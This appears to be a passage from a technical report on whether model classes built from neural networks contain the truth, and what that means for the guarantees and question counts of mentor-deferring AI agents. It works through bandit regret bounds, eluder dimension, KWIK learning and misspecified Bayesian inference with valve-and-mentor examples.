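An agent will meet only finitely many situations in its lifetime, and a wide enough network can match the truth on all of them exactly, so the agent doesn't need a good model of every possible input. Zhou, Li and Gu (2019) use this to prove a guarantee for the NeuralUCB algorithm in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*.

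The setting is a *contextual bandit*. In each of T rounds, the learner sees K options, each described by a list of numbers called its context. The learner picks one option and receives a reward equal to h(x) plus noise, where x is that option's context. The function h is unknown and can be any function with values between 0 and 1.

The proof uses the *neural tangent kernel*. When a small training step raises an untrained, very wide network's output on one context, the kernel measures how much the output on another context also rises. The values for all pairs of contexts form a matrix H with TK rows and columns. Zhou and colleagues assume that H is invertible, which is true as long as no two contexts point in exactly the same direction.

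Zhou and colleagues then replace the network with its linear approximation around its random starting weights. Matching h on one context now means solving one linear equation for the change in the weights. There are TK equations and many more weights. Since H is invertible, the equations are independent with high probability if the network is wide enough, so some setting of the weights makes the linear approximation equal to h on every context in the run. Realizability is normally an assumption about the world, but here it follows from the width of the network. They point out that this setting of the weights isn't a true parameter of the reward function and exists only for the analysis.

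From here, the proof resembles those for the Bayesian agents. The algorithm keeps a region of plausible weights around its current estimate, and with high probability the matching setting stays inside the region in every round. The region plays the same role as a top set. NeuralUCB uses it optimistically, picking the option with the highest plausible reward. That is reasonable in a bandit, where a bad choice affects only that round's reward. An agent that faces irreversible choices would need to judge options by their lowest plausible reward instead.

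The difficulty that realizability usually hides reappears in the bound on *regret*, the total expected reward lost by not always choosing the best option. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

√(d̃T) · √max(d̃, hᵀH⁻¹h),

where h now stands for the list of true rewards on all the contexts.

The quantity hᵀH⁻¹h is a squared *norm*, which measures how far the weights have to move to fit the rewards. Suppose there are two contexts, each with a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.99 with the other, so that the network treats them as nearly identical. The squared norm is about 1 if both have a reward of 1, but about 50 if one has a reward of 1 and the other 0. The network can represent either case exactly, but the weights have to move much farther in the second. The valve mentor's decisions near the threshold are like the second case, since the readings 0.499 and 0.501 are almost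 the same but require opposite settings.

d̃ is the *effective dimension*, roughly the number of independent ways in which the contexts differ, as measured by the kernel. Zhou and colleagues define it as log det(I + H/λ) / log(1 + TK/λ), where λ controls how strongly training penalizes large changes in the weights. With 10,000 rounds, four options in each, and λ = 1, d̃ would be about 2,600 if every context were unrelated to every other, because H would be the identity matrix. The bound would then be at least 260,000, although no learner can lose more than 10,000 in 10,000 rounds. If nearly all the differences lay in ten directions, d̃ would be about 10, and with a small norm the bound would be about 1,000.

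The designer also has to give the algorithm a number S at least √2 times the norm, which requires knowing in advance roughly how complicated the truth is. Similarly, the designers of the Bayesian agents have to set α or β according to a prior weight they can't observe.

Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023) showed in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* that the bound grows at least in proportion to T, and so is uninformative, if the list of rewards has a component of at least some fixed size along every eigenvector of H. The algorithm's actual regret may be much lower than the bound. Later guarantees have similar terms. *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) describes bounds in which a complexity term that depends on the network's kernel multiplies √T.

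Deb and colleagues also propose an algorithm whose regret bound grows as √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, and does not depend on an effective dimension. That bound can't hold for arbitrary rewards if its constants are independent of the rewards. Suppose each new context is unrelated to all the earlier ones, and a coin flip decided its reward in advance. No learner can then do better than chance, so regret must grow in proportion to T, even though a wide network can represent all the coin flips. Either the constants depend on how hard the rewards are to predict, or the theorem needs another assumption.

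The theory also requires much wider networks than Zhou and colleagues tested. Their exact-fit lemma requires a width that grows with the fourth power of TK. Their synthetic experiments had 10,000 rounds (T) and four options (K), so that factor alone is about 2.6 × 10¹⁸. Their network had a width of 20 and 420 weights. A linear approximation with 420 weights can't in general match 40,000 contexts exactly, so the argument for realizability didn't apply. They say the required width is probably an overestimate.

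Despite its size, the small network had much lower regret than a linear method on three nonlinear reward functions. A network with a width of 100 also did well on four real datasets recast as bandits. NeuralUCB beat a version of the algorithm that kept the linear approximation fixed, which suggests that adapting the features during training helped. Exact representation doesn't explain the small network's results, so they are better evidence for the benefits of training than for any guarantee from width.

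### Broad classes with soft preferences

An exact fit on every context is possible whatever the rewards are, so it can't explain how a learner predicts the next reward. The learner must also prefer some fits to others. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) distinguish a model's *support*, the set of functions to which its prior gives some probability, from its *inductive bias*, the way the prior spreads probability over those functions. They recommend a broad support with an inductive bias that suits the problem. A linear model has a narrow support, and its posterior can quickly concentrate on a wrong answer, as the straight-line agent's did in the valve example. A large general-purpose network has a broad support but may spread its probability too thinly to learn quickly. A convolutional network can combine a broad support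 with a useful bias, because its structure builds in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it is in an image.

Wilson later recommended large models with a soft preference for simplicity, based on the same reasoning. Ryabko has also proved results in prediction theory that favor enlarging a class until it contains the truth over relying on a class that doesn't.

This is good advice for a learner that wants accurate predictions. But a broad support only means that the prior probability near the truth is above zero. When a network's weights are real numbers with a smooth prior, any exact setting has probability zero. The theorems about the pessimistic agent and the imitator assume a countable list of models, each with positive prior probability, so one would have to round the network's weights to finitely many values before applying them. The truth then has to be exactly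 one of the rounded functions, because the theorems don't cover a truth that lies between two of them.

### Histories and fixed-size networks

The approximation theorems apply to inputs of a fixed length within a bounded region, but Cohen and Hutter let both the environment and the mentor depend on the entire history of actions, observations and rewards, which gets longer at every step. They do this because an agent in a complex world rarely sees the same state twice, and an action that was safe in some state may not be safe there later.

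If the agent's lifetime has a limit, the theorem does apply. A history of 1,000 steps with one gauge reading per step is a point in a 1,000-dimensional cube. But by the earlier count, approximating every Lipschitz function of such histories to within 0.1 would take at least 10⁵⁰⁰ weights.

The agent could also encode the history as one number, writing a 1 for each step with an alarm and a 0 for each step without one, as digits after a decimal point with the most recent step first. The input then stays between 0 and 1 however long the run is. But digits far to the right barely change the number, so a continuous function of it can depend only slightly on the distant past. If the mentor keeps the valve shut forever once any alarm has sounded, that policy isn't continuous in this encoding, so the universal approximation theorem doesn't cover it. A network that carries a memory from step to step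 could easily represent the policy by storing only whether an alarm has ever sounded. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that small errors in such a memory stay small over an unlimited run.

A fixed network also does a fixed amount of computation. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, pass their input through the same number of layers however long it is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that transformers whose numerical precision grows logarithmically with input length can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. If TC⁰ is smaller than the related class NC¹, as complexity theorists generally assume, these transformers cannot solve some tasks that look easy.

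Suppose an operator keeps rearranging the labels on five valves, and the mentor always opens the valve currently labeled 1. A person can find that valve by keeping a list of the five labels and updating it after each rearrangement. No fixed transformer of this kind can find it in a single pass for rearrangement records of every length.

The limit changes if the transformer can write down intermediate steps and read them back. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the gain depends on the number of steps. A logarithmic number adds only a little, while a number proportional to the length of the input is enough for tasks like the one with the valves. With a polynomial number, a slightly generalized transformer can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. A class of transformers that reason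 in writing is therefore much richer than its number of layers suggests, which strengthens the case for capacity.

Written reasoning makes the cautious imitator harder to build, because the imitator needs each model's probability for each action. If a model first writes a randomly sampled chain of reasoning, its probability for an action is a sum over every chain it might have written. An agent can estimate the sum by sampling. But a thousand samples will usually not include an action with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so they can't show whether the model would take that action rarely or never.

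Limits on computation also affect which questions an agent can formulate. Kratsios and colleagues compare learners that must choose all their questions in advance with learners that choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. Each answer gives the exact value of an unknown function at one point. They call a learner "realizable" if a ReLU network of bounded size can carry out its steps, which differs from the meaning used in this report.

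In one constructed family of problems, choosing questions one at a time gives no advantage to a learner with unlimited computation but helps a bounded network, because an answer can replace a calculation that is too hard for the network. In a second family, the earlier answers determine where the most informative question lies, but finding it takes a hard calculation. An unlimited learner therefore gains from choosing its questions as it goes, while a bounded network does not. The first result is encouraging for mentor-deferring agents because it suggests that a mentor can make up for some of what a network can't compute. The second shows that a bounded agent may fail to find the question it most needs to ask. Both families were constructed to prove that these effects can occur, so they don't show how often either occurs in practice.

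### A model inside the world it models

Making the network larger doesn't remove the last objection, because the network is part of the world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that an agent inside its environment can't hold a complete model of it, since the environment includes the agent and much else. For example, a computer whose memory is full can't also store an exact copy of that memory and the state of everything around it.

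The objection is weaker for the agents discussed here because their world-models take the agent's action as an input and predict only what follows, so they don't have to predict what the agent will do. The models can leave out the agent's computer as long as it affects the world only through the chosen actions. This condition fails if, for example, someone reads the computer's memory or another machine runs a copy of it.

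A competitor that can copy the agent's predictor is a problem even for very large classes. Suppose the competitor runs the copy, checks which of two outcomes it assigns a higher probability, and brings about the other one. Any predictor copied this way will be wrong about the competitor. A larger predictor doesn't help if the competitor can copy that one too.

The same thing happens in Cohen and Hutter's class of programs with limited time and memory. The agent has to run every program in the class, so it generally needs more time and memory than any one program is allowed. The class may therefore exclude a world in which another machine runs the same agent. Raising the limit also raises the agent's requirements.

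Cohen has replied that imitation avoids much of this. An imitator needs a model of the mentor, and the mentor's brain doesn't contain the imitator's computer. In theory, then, a class of programs could include an exact model of the mentor without including a model of the machine that runs the class. Cohen also grants that nobody can compute every hypothesis simpler than a human brain in practice.

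I think this reply works against the objection about self-reference, as long as the mentor isn't consulting the imitator.

If the mentor asks the imitator for advice before answering, a model of the mentor has to include the imitator after all. Demski's answer to Cohen is that, in practice, different models of a person are likely to be right about different quirks, and no single model will be right about all of them. If one quirk suddenly becomes important, a model that was good in every other respect can lose most of its weight before it adapts. This problem would remain even if the imitator's computer were on another planet.

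Game theorists have studied the self-reference problem as the *grain of truth* problem. A player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives some positive probability to the strategies that the other players follow. When all the players reason in the same way, this requires a class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Most classes that people tried were either very small or did not contain those responses.

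*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a large class that does. The construction uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. Each question asks whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above some number p. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

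The oracle's freedom to answer randomly prevents contradictions. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with a probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and a random answer is allowed at that probability.

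With such an oracle, the class contains every computable policy and the Bayes-optimal policies for priors over the class. Leike and colleagues prove that agents acting on a hypothesis sampled from their posterior eventually respond approximately optimally to one another, even in an unknown computable environment. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the construction to a wider range of games and applies it to agents that predict their own behavior.

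These results show that realizability is logically possible in a world containing other learners of the same kind, but they don't show that a network can achieve it. The constructions are *limit-computable*, which means a program can produce guesses that approach the right answer, but there is in general no way to tell how close the current guess is. They also depend on a class with no bound on the size of its programs. Realizability isn't guaranteed for networks of one fixed size, because the best response to an opponent of that size may require simulating the opponent and then doing further work, which can take a larger network.

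## What a larger class costs in questions to the mentor

A larger class is more likely to contain the true model, but it also contains more models that fit the data so far and make different predictions about what comes next. Most mentor-deferring agents ask the mentor when their plausible models' predictions differ. With a larger class, we can therefore be more confident that the agent will act safely, but we have less reason to expect it to stop asking soon.

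### Be right or ask

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defined KWIK learning, in which the learner's questions are easy to count. An adversary picks a true function from a known class H and presents inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either gives an output or answers "I don't know". If it answers "I don't know", it then observes the true output, possibly with noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, every output the learner gives must be within ε of the truth. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay below a fixed bound. For a mentor-deferring agent, each of these answers is a question to the mentor.

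The KWIK definition assumes realizability. If the true function is outside H, the limit on questions still applies, but the outputs no longer have to be accurate. A learner with the wrong class can therefore stop asking while it is still wrong, as the straight-line agent at the valve did. A later variant, in *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, allows for some approximation error.

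For a finite class and noise-free answers, Li, Littman and Walsh describe an *enumeration algorithm*. It keeps a list of the functions that fit every answer so far. If they all give the same output for a new input, the algorithm returns that output, which must be right because the true function is on the list. If they disagree, it queries the mentor and deletes every function that was wrong. Each query removes at least one function, so the algorithm makes at most |H| − 1 queries.

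An algorithm may need few questions compared with the number of situations it must predict. "Knows What It Knows" gives the example of a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second regular is there to keep the peace. With 20 regulars, there are over a million possible groups on a given night but only 380 ways to assign the two roles. Each question rules out at least one assignment, so the algorithm can predict every fight after at most 379 questions.

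Other classes can require far more questions. Suppose the valve mentor watches a panel of n switches and opens the valve for exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible settings. Until the learner has seen that setting, any untried setting could be the one, so in the worst case it has to ask 2ⁿ − 1 times. With 20 switches, that is 1,048,575 questions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, uses this class to show how much the number of questions depends on forbidding mistakes. A learner that may make one mistake needs no questions, because it can keep the valve shut until that turns out to be wrong. In a dangerous environment, though, that one mistake could be the catastrophe.

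### Counting networks

A network with P weights of b bits each has 2^(bP) possible settings, so |H| can be that large. The small network that Zhou and colleagues tested had 420 weights. At 16 bits per weight, the enumeration bound is about 10²⁰²³ questions, and each extra weight multiplies it by 65,536. The number of distinct functions is smaller, because many settings compute the same function, but the list would still be too long to store. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, calls this the enumeration algorithm's main drawback.

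The number of mistakes grows far more slowly. For yes-or-no outputs, a learner can follow the majority of the functions still on its list. Each mistake then removes at least half of them, so the learner makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, which is bP, or 6,720 for the small network. Sayedi and colleagues also describe learners that ask some questions and make some mistakes. A learner allowed k mistakes needs at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) questions. For the small network, this bound falls below a million only if the learner is allowed at least 632 mistakes. These learners also find out the right answer after every prediction, whereas an agent that acts without asking usually doesn't find out what the mentor would have done.

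### Two dimensions

The number of functions is a crude measure, because some infinite classes are easy to learn. If the truth is a linear function of d inputs and the answers have no noise, d questions are enough, because every later input is a combination of earlier ones and the learner can calculate the output. Noise increases the number of questions needed. Even for a single coin, Li, Littman and Walsh's bound for learning the probability of heads to within 0.01 with 99 percent confidence is about 26,500 observations.

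The Littlestone dimension in Plaut and colleagues' guarantees counts the mistakes an adversary can force. The *eluder dimension*, which Russo and Van Roy introduced, is closer to a count of questions. It is the length of the longest sequence of inputs such that, for each input, some function in the class nearly matches the truth on all the earlier inputs but differs from it by more than ε on that one. With noise-free yes-or-no answers, it is exactly the largest number of questions an adversary can force the enumeration algorithm to ask.

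The Littlestone dimension and the eluder dimension can differ greatly. Suppose the pressure gauge has 999 possible readings, and the mentor's policy is one of 1,000 thresholds, including "never open". The Littlestone dimension is 9, because an agent that follows the majority of the remaining thresholds eliminates at least half of them with each mistake. The eluder dimension is 999, because if the mentor never opens the valve, an adversary can present the readings from lowest to highest, and each answer of "shut" eliminates only one threshold.

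Li, Foster and colleagues (2021) prove in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* that an adversary can force an agent with a yes-or-no class to ask unlimited questions only if the class contains arbitrarily large copies of the thresholds or the panel.

Even very small networks have the panel problem. Li, Foster and colleagues show that a single ReLU unit with d inputs and weights of overall size at most R has an eluder dimension of at least (R/4ε)^(d/2). With R = 4 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 100,000 for ten inputs and 10⁵⁰ for a hundred. The proof uses many well-separated directions. For each direction, some setting of the unit outputs a small positive number in that direction and zero in all the others. If the true output is zero everywhere, the learner has to check every direction separately, just as it had to check every setting of the panel.

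Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved a similar bound, which grows like ε^(−(d−1)). They also proved a result that isolates the effect of using a larger class. The true reward in their example is a linear function of the action, so a linear class would have been enough, though the class of all two-layer networks of width d also contains it. An agent that considers all of these networks and always tries the action with the highest plausible reward needs exponentially many attempts. There is always some network that fits the data and predicts a bump of high reward in an untried direction, and checking one direction rules out only a tiny fraction of the possible bumps. An agent that asks a mentor whenever its models disagree would have the same problem with these bumps.

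These are worst cases. The bumps depend on the flat part of the ReLU, and a single unit has a small eluder dimension if its activation always rises at some minimum rate. Li, Foster and colleagues also note that guarantees based on the eluder dimension are sometimes too loose. NeuralUCB's bound uses an effective dimension instead, but Dong and colleagues infer that this must also be exponential on their hardest examples.

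Plaut and colleagues avoid the exponential number of questions by allowing mistakes that do little harm. In their 2024 bound on the expected number of questions, the part that depends on the policy class is proportional to the class's VC or Littlestone dimension. For a ReLU network, the VC dimension is at most about the square of the number of weights, so a larger network may need more questions, but not exponentially more. The bound also grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) over T steps, where n is the number of input dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on the share of steps spent asking takes about four trillion times as many steps. The result also assumes local generalization, which rules out a panel where one setting is deadly and its close neighbors are safe.

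### The travel agency

The imitator's travel-agency example shows that an agent can ask far fewer questions than its bound allows. The mentor chooses four yes-or-no restaurant features for each of three clients, and says yes to each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible policies. Cohen and colleagues set α to 10⁻¹⁴, and the imitator averaged about 487 questions in runs of 32,768 steps.

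Their theorem bounds the expected sum of the cubed query probabilities by

|A| α⁻³ (24/w(π) + 12),

where |A| is the number of actions. There are 17 actions here, one for each combination of features and one for doing nothing. With a uniform prior, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. But 32,768 cubed probabilities can't add up to more than 32,768, so the theorem puts no useful limit on questions in a run of this length.

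A rough calculation gives a much better estimate. It measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. If the mentor says yes to a feature with probability 2/3, each answer favors 2/3 over 1/3 by a third of a bit on average. The imitator drops a rival policy once the rival's weight falls below about 10⁻¹⁴ of the total, which takes 46.5 bits. That is about 140 answers per client, or 420 in total, which is close to 487. By this reasoning, the number of questions grows with the logarithm of 1/α, while the theorem's bound grows with the cube of 1/α. Cohen and colleagues say they don't know whether the cubic dependence can be improved.

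For the 420-weight network, a uniform prior over its settings would give the truth a weight of 2⁻⁶⁷²⁰, and α would have to be smaller still. By the same arithmetic, about 20,000 questions would be enough under the optimistic assumption that every rival steadily lost a third of a bit per answer.

The travel agency example is good evidence that the bound is loose, but not that a large class of networks needs few questions. In the example, every recommendation tests four features at once, and any policy that is wrong about a client disagrees with the mentor each time that client needs a restaurant. A network can match the mentor everywhere except in one rare situation, and the mentor's answers about other situations are no evidence against it.

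### Counting some functions more than others

I think it is right to reply that the settings of the weights should not all count equally. But the argument then depends on the prior or the training procedure favoring the right functions, and a network's capacity does not ensure that.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a prior that favors simple policies by halving a policy's weight for each extra bit in its program. A mentor policy that takes 100 bits to describe then has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰, and adding more long programs to the class barely changes this. They worry that program lengths depend on the programming language, and they see no clear criteria for choosing one.

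Rare exceptions are still a problem. Suppose the simplest policy for the 20-switch panel is to keep the valve shut, and naming one setting where the valve opens takes 20 more bits. Each policy with one such exception then has about a millionth of the simple policy's weight. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, all million of these policies stay in the top set, and the imitator asks at every new setting. Raising α to 10⁻⁴ drops them all, so the imitator never asks. This saves a million questions but is safe only if the mentor's policy has no exceptions.

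Another version relies on the warm-up that Cohen and Hutter suggested, in which the mentor acts alone before the count of questions begins. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the weight on the truth nearly doubles at any step where half the models confidently predict the wrong action. Twenty such steps would be more than enough to single out one policy among 531,441. They also describe a bad case, in which one model disagrees with the mentor only at step 1, another only at step 2, and so on, so the warm-up removes one model per step. Recordings of the mentor may be easier to obtain than live answers, but they help only if they include situations where the remaining models disagree.

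The most recent version comes from research on compression. A *PAC-Bayes bound* limits a model's average error on new data using its average error on the training data and a penalty for straying from a prior. If the prior favors short descriptions and errors count from 0 to 1, a simple form of the bound is

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where L is the length in bits of a code for the trained model and n is the number of independent examples. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and it doesn't require the class to contain the truth.

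*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi et al., 2026) reports unusually short codes for language models. A student model generates candidate training data, and a stronger teacher model picks which samples the student trains on. Anyone with the list of picks can rebuild the student, so the list is a compressed copy of it. The list's length depends on how much the teacher and student disagree, not directly on the number of weights. For models trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, the code is roughly one bit per weight. At a fixed level of performance, larger models had shorter codes than smaller ones.

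The best evidence against counting a network's possible settings is that a larger network can learn a simpler function. But even at one bit per weight, a model with a billion weights takes a billion bits to describe, which corresponds to a prior probability of about 10^(−300,000,000). The PAC-Bayes bound can tolerate such a small prior because the model trains on 20 billion tokens, but no mentor can answer that many questions.

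The code can be far shorter if it describes only the changes to a pretrained model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this for the later stages of language-model training. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, do it for models that check whether another model's responses are safe. In their most extreme example, they adapt a model with eight billion weights using one two-bit number for each of its 32 layers and a single 16-bit scale, a total of 80 bits. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the simple bound above would put the true error less than 6 percentage points above the training error. Across five models and four benchmarks, the tightness of the bounds depended more on the size of the adaptation than on the size of the model.

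A mentor-deferring agent would need more than this bound, which covers only average error on data from the same source as the training examples. Lamb and colleagues say that anyone who changes that source has to recalculate the bound, and an agent can change the source just by acting. The agent also can't work out from a low average error which decisions to hand over, and all the errors could be in the rare situations where a mistake is fatal.

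The 80 bits are enough only because the pretrained model could already judge safety well. If it couldn't, such a small change would leave a high training error and therefore a high bound. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) makes the same point about prompts, where an uninformative prior can make the bound useless and an informative one helps if it captures the structure of the data.

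## Bayesian guarantees when the class holds only a close model

PAC-Bayes bounds and a basic guarantee about Bayesian prediction both hold whether or not the class contains the true model. If some model in the class is close to the truth, the Bayesian guarantee limits how badly an agent predicts over a whole run. This is not enough for the safety proofs, which rely on the true model staying in the top set, because a model that is only close can drop out.

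### The error budget

Suppose an agent predicts with the average of its models, weighted by the current posterior. This average is called the *mixture*. The mixture's probability for a whole sequence of n observations is the sum, over all the models, of prior weight times the model's probability for that sequence. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. For a model ν with prior weight w,

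mixture(x₁…xₙ) ≥ w · ν(x₁…xₙ).

A predictor's *log-loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Taking logarithms of the inequality shows that the mixture's total log-loss is at most ln(1/w) above ν's. If ν's expected log-loss is ε per step above the truth's, the mixture's expected total excess over the truth is at most

ln(1/w) + nε.

Ryabko (2019) points out in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors* that the comparison with ν holds for any countable class and any data source.

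When the class contains the truth, ε is zero and the agent has a fixed error budget for its lifetime. With w at one in a million, the budget is 13.8 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Suppose the mentor never opens a certain valve, but the mixture gives opening it a probability of one half. Each such prediction uses 0.69 nats of the budget, so the agent can expect to make fewer than 20 of them in total.

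With ε = 10⁻⁴, the budget grows by 100 nats every million steps, enough for 144 more of these errors. The *variation distance* between two predictors is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. By Pinsker's inequality, its average over the run is at most the square root of half the average excess log-loss. Over a million steps, the 100 nats alone give a bound of about 0.7 percent, and the prior term raises it to 0.75 percent.

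An agent that acts by sampling from the mixture could therefore depart from the mentor's choices up to about 7,500 times in the first million steps, compared with about 2,600 if the class contained the truth. After 100 million steps, the limits are about 710,000 and 26,000, because the first grows roughly in proportion to time and the second with its square root.

For a network, the prior term can easily be larger than the misfit term. A uniform prior over the settings of the 420-weight network makes ln(1/w) about 4,700 nats, which equals the total misfit over 47 million steps at 10⁻⁴ nats per step. Over a million steps, the average variation distance could then be nearly 5 percent. Enlarging the class may reduce ε, but it usually also reduces w.

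### When a good model leaves the top set

The exact-case proof works because μ(x) cancels in the expected multiplier of 1/w. For a close model ν, that multiplier is the sum of μ(x) · m(x)/ν(x), in which μ(x) and ν(x) don't cancel. For example, if a coin is fair and two equally weighted models give heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the expected multiplier for the 0.6 model is 0.5 × 0.5/0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5/0.4, or about 1.04. The value of 1/w for that model therefore rises in expectation, and Doob's inequality no longer limits how far.

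A model leaves the top set after roughly ln(1/α)/Δ observations if a rival with the same prior weight fits better by Δ nats per observed step. With Δ = 10⁻⁴ and α = 10⁻⁶, that is about 138,000 observations. Giving the model a thousandfold advantage in prior weight would delay its exit by another 69,000 observations, and reducing α to 10⁻¹² would only double the original time.

Part of the martingale argument can be rescued. The truth generates the data even when the class lacks it, so the mixture's probability for the data divided by the truth's still doesn't rise on average. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the close model's weight never falls below

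δ · w · e^(−G),

where G is the amount by which the model's total log-loss exceeds the truth's so far. This gives an approximate version of the top-set theorem for a limited lifetime. But if G reaches 100 nats, w is 10⁻⁶ and δ is 1 percent, α has to be about 4 × 10⁻⁵².

G grows more slowly for the cautious imitator than for an agent that learns from every step, because Cohen and colleagues update the imitator's posterior only on the mentor's answers. At 10⁻⁴ nats per answer, 500 answers add only 0.05 to G. This assumes the close model is as accurate on those questions as elsewhere, which may be wrong because the imitator asks the mentor when its plausible models disagree.

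An average gap also conceals where a model is wrong. Suppose a mentor opens one of two identical valves at random, except that an alarm sounds on one step in 10,000 and the mentor then keeps both shut. An agent has two models with equal prior weights:

- The careful model is right about the alarm but gives the left valve a probability of 51 percent on ordinary steps. Its gap is about 2 × 10⁻⁴ nats per step.
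- The careless model is right about ordinary steps but gives shutting both valves a probability of only 37 percent during an alarm. Its gap is one nat per alarm, or 10⁻⁴ nats per step.

If the agent watches the mentor at every step, the careless model gains 10⁻⁴ nats per step over the careful one. With α at 10⁻⁶, the agent discards the careful model after about 138,000 steps, which include about 14 alarms. An imitator that then takes over will open a valve without asking during 63 percent of alarms.

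The result changes if the imitator learns only by asking. While both models are in the top set, it asks on 1 percent of ordinary steps and 63 percent of alarms. Alarms then make up about 0.6 percent of its questions instead of 0.01 percent, enough for the evidence to favor the careful model. A long warm-up, which helps when the class contains the truth, can therefore remove the careful model, the one the imitator most needs.

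### Asking forever or agreeing on a mistake

The imitator can fail by settling on a wrong model and no longer asking the mentor. Suppose the mentor picks the left or right valve with equal probability, but the imitator's only models are 60/40 and 40/60. The imitator opens each valve itself with probability 0.4 and asks with probability 0.2. Each answer shifts the odds between the models by a factor of 1.5 toward one or the other. With α at 10⁻⁶, one model drops out when the mentor has picked one valve 35 more times than the other. This takes an average of 35², or 1,225, answers, which is about 6,100 steps.

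With only one model left, no disagreement between models can prompt a question, so the imitator never asks or learns again and keeps picking one valve 60 percent of the time. If the models were 50.7/49.3 and 49.3/50.7, each about 10⁻⁴ nats from the truth, the same thing would happen after about 240,000 answers. The permanent error would be only 0.7 percentage points, which hardly matters when the valves are identical. The same average gap would matter much more if it came from a large error during alarms.

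The imitator can also fail in the opposite way, by never asking less often. Suppose the mentor instead alternates, picking left the first time the imitator asks, right the next time, and so on. Successive answers cancel, so neither the 60/40 nor the 40/60 model ever becomes more than 1.5 times as likely as the other. Both stay in the top set, and the imitator keeps asking on one step in five forever. The sum of the cubed query probabilities, which has a finite expected value when the class contains the mentor's policy, now grows without limit.

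This can happen even when the best model is close on average. If the mentor faces the choice on only one step in 10,000 and everything else is predictable, either model is within 10⁻⁴ nats per step of the truth. The imitator then asks roughly two questions every 100,000 steps, which a mentor could tolerate. Endless questions are also easy to notice, but an imitator that has settled on a mistake looks exactly like one that has finished learning.

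### Where the posterior goes

Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, a posterior over wrong models becomes confined to a set that can contain several models, and that it need not converge to any fixed distribution over them. A learner that watched every random valve choice would behave this way. The 60/40 and 40/60 models fit equally well, so the odds between them would repeatedly swing past a million to one in each direction.

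Kleijn and van der Vaart proved in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006) that the posterior settles near the closest models under certain conditions on the prior and the size of the class. These conditions are stronger than those for a correct class, and they can fail in ordinary problems.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) constructed such a problem in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. They tossed a fair coin for each data point. On heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1, and y was noise around zero. On tails, the point was exactly (0, 0). A Bayesian learner fitted polynomials of degree up to 50, with the noise assumed to be equally large at every x. The best model in the class is the flat line y = 0, which is also the simplest and has substantial prior weight. Yet in their experiments, the posterior moved to more and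 more complex models as data accumulated, and it predicted y poorly. The same learner did well without the points at (0, 0), even though those points lie exactly on the correct line.

The error budget still held, because the mixture's log-loss was lower than the flat line's. A mixture can do this by making predictions unlike those of any member. For example, polynomials that agree near zero and spread apart elsewhere can together imitate noise that varies with x. An agent that asks its mentor when its models disagree would probably keep asking about this noise, although no answer could remove it.

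Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to raise each model's likelihood to a power η before applying Bayes' rule. At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian learning, and at η = 0 the data have no effect. Their SafeBayes method chooses η from the data and picked about 0.4 in the polynomial example. SafeBayes predicted far better than ordinary Bayes when the model class was wrong and hardly worse when the class was right. In the earlier example, though, an η of 0.4 would only delay the exit from the top set, from 138,000 observations to about 345,000. Grünwald and van Ommen write that whether such failures occur in real data needs further study.

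Ryabko proved a more drastic result: for a certain class of models, every Bayesian mixture does badly although another predictor does well. The class contains one model for each sequence of zeros and ones in which the share of ones approaches some fixed p, such as 11 percent. As long as the data match its sequence, each model predicts 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. After the first mismatch, it always predicts the symbol 2.

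When p is 11 percent, a model loses about half a bit per step on its own sequence. A mixture has to divide its prior among exponentially many sequences, which adds another half a bit of loss per step on average. The mixture therefore does no better than guessing zero or one with equal probability. The plain biased coin loses only half a bit per step on all these sequences, but it isn't in the class.

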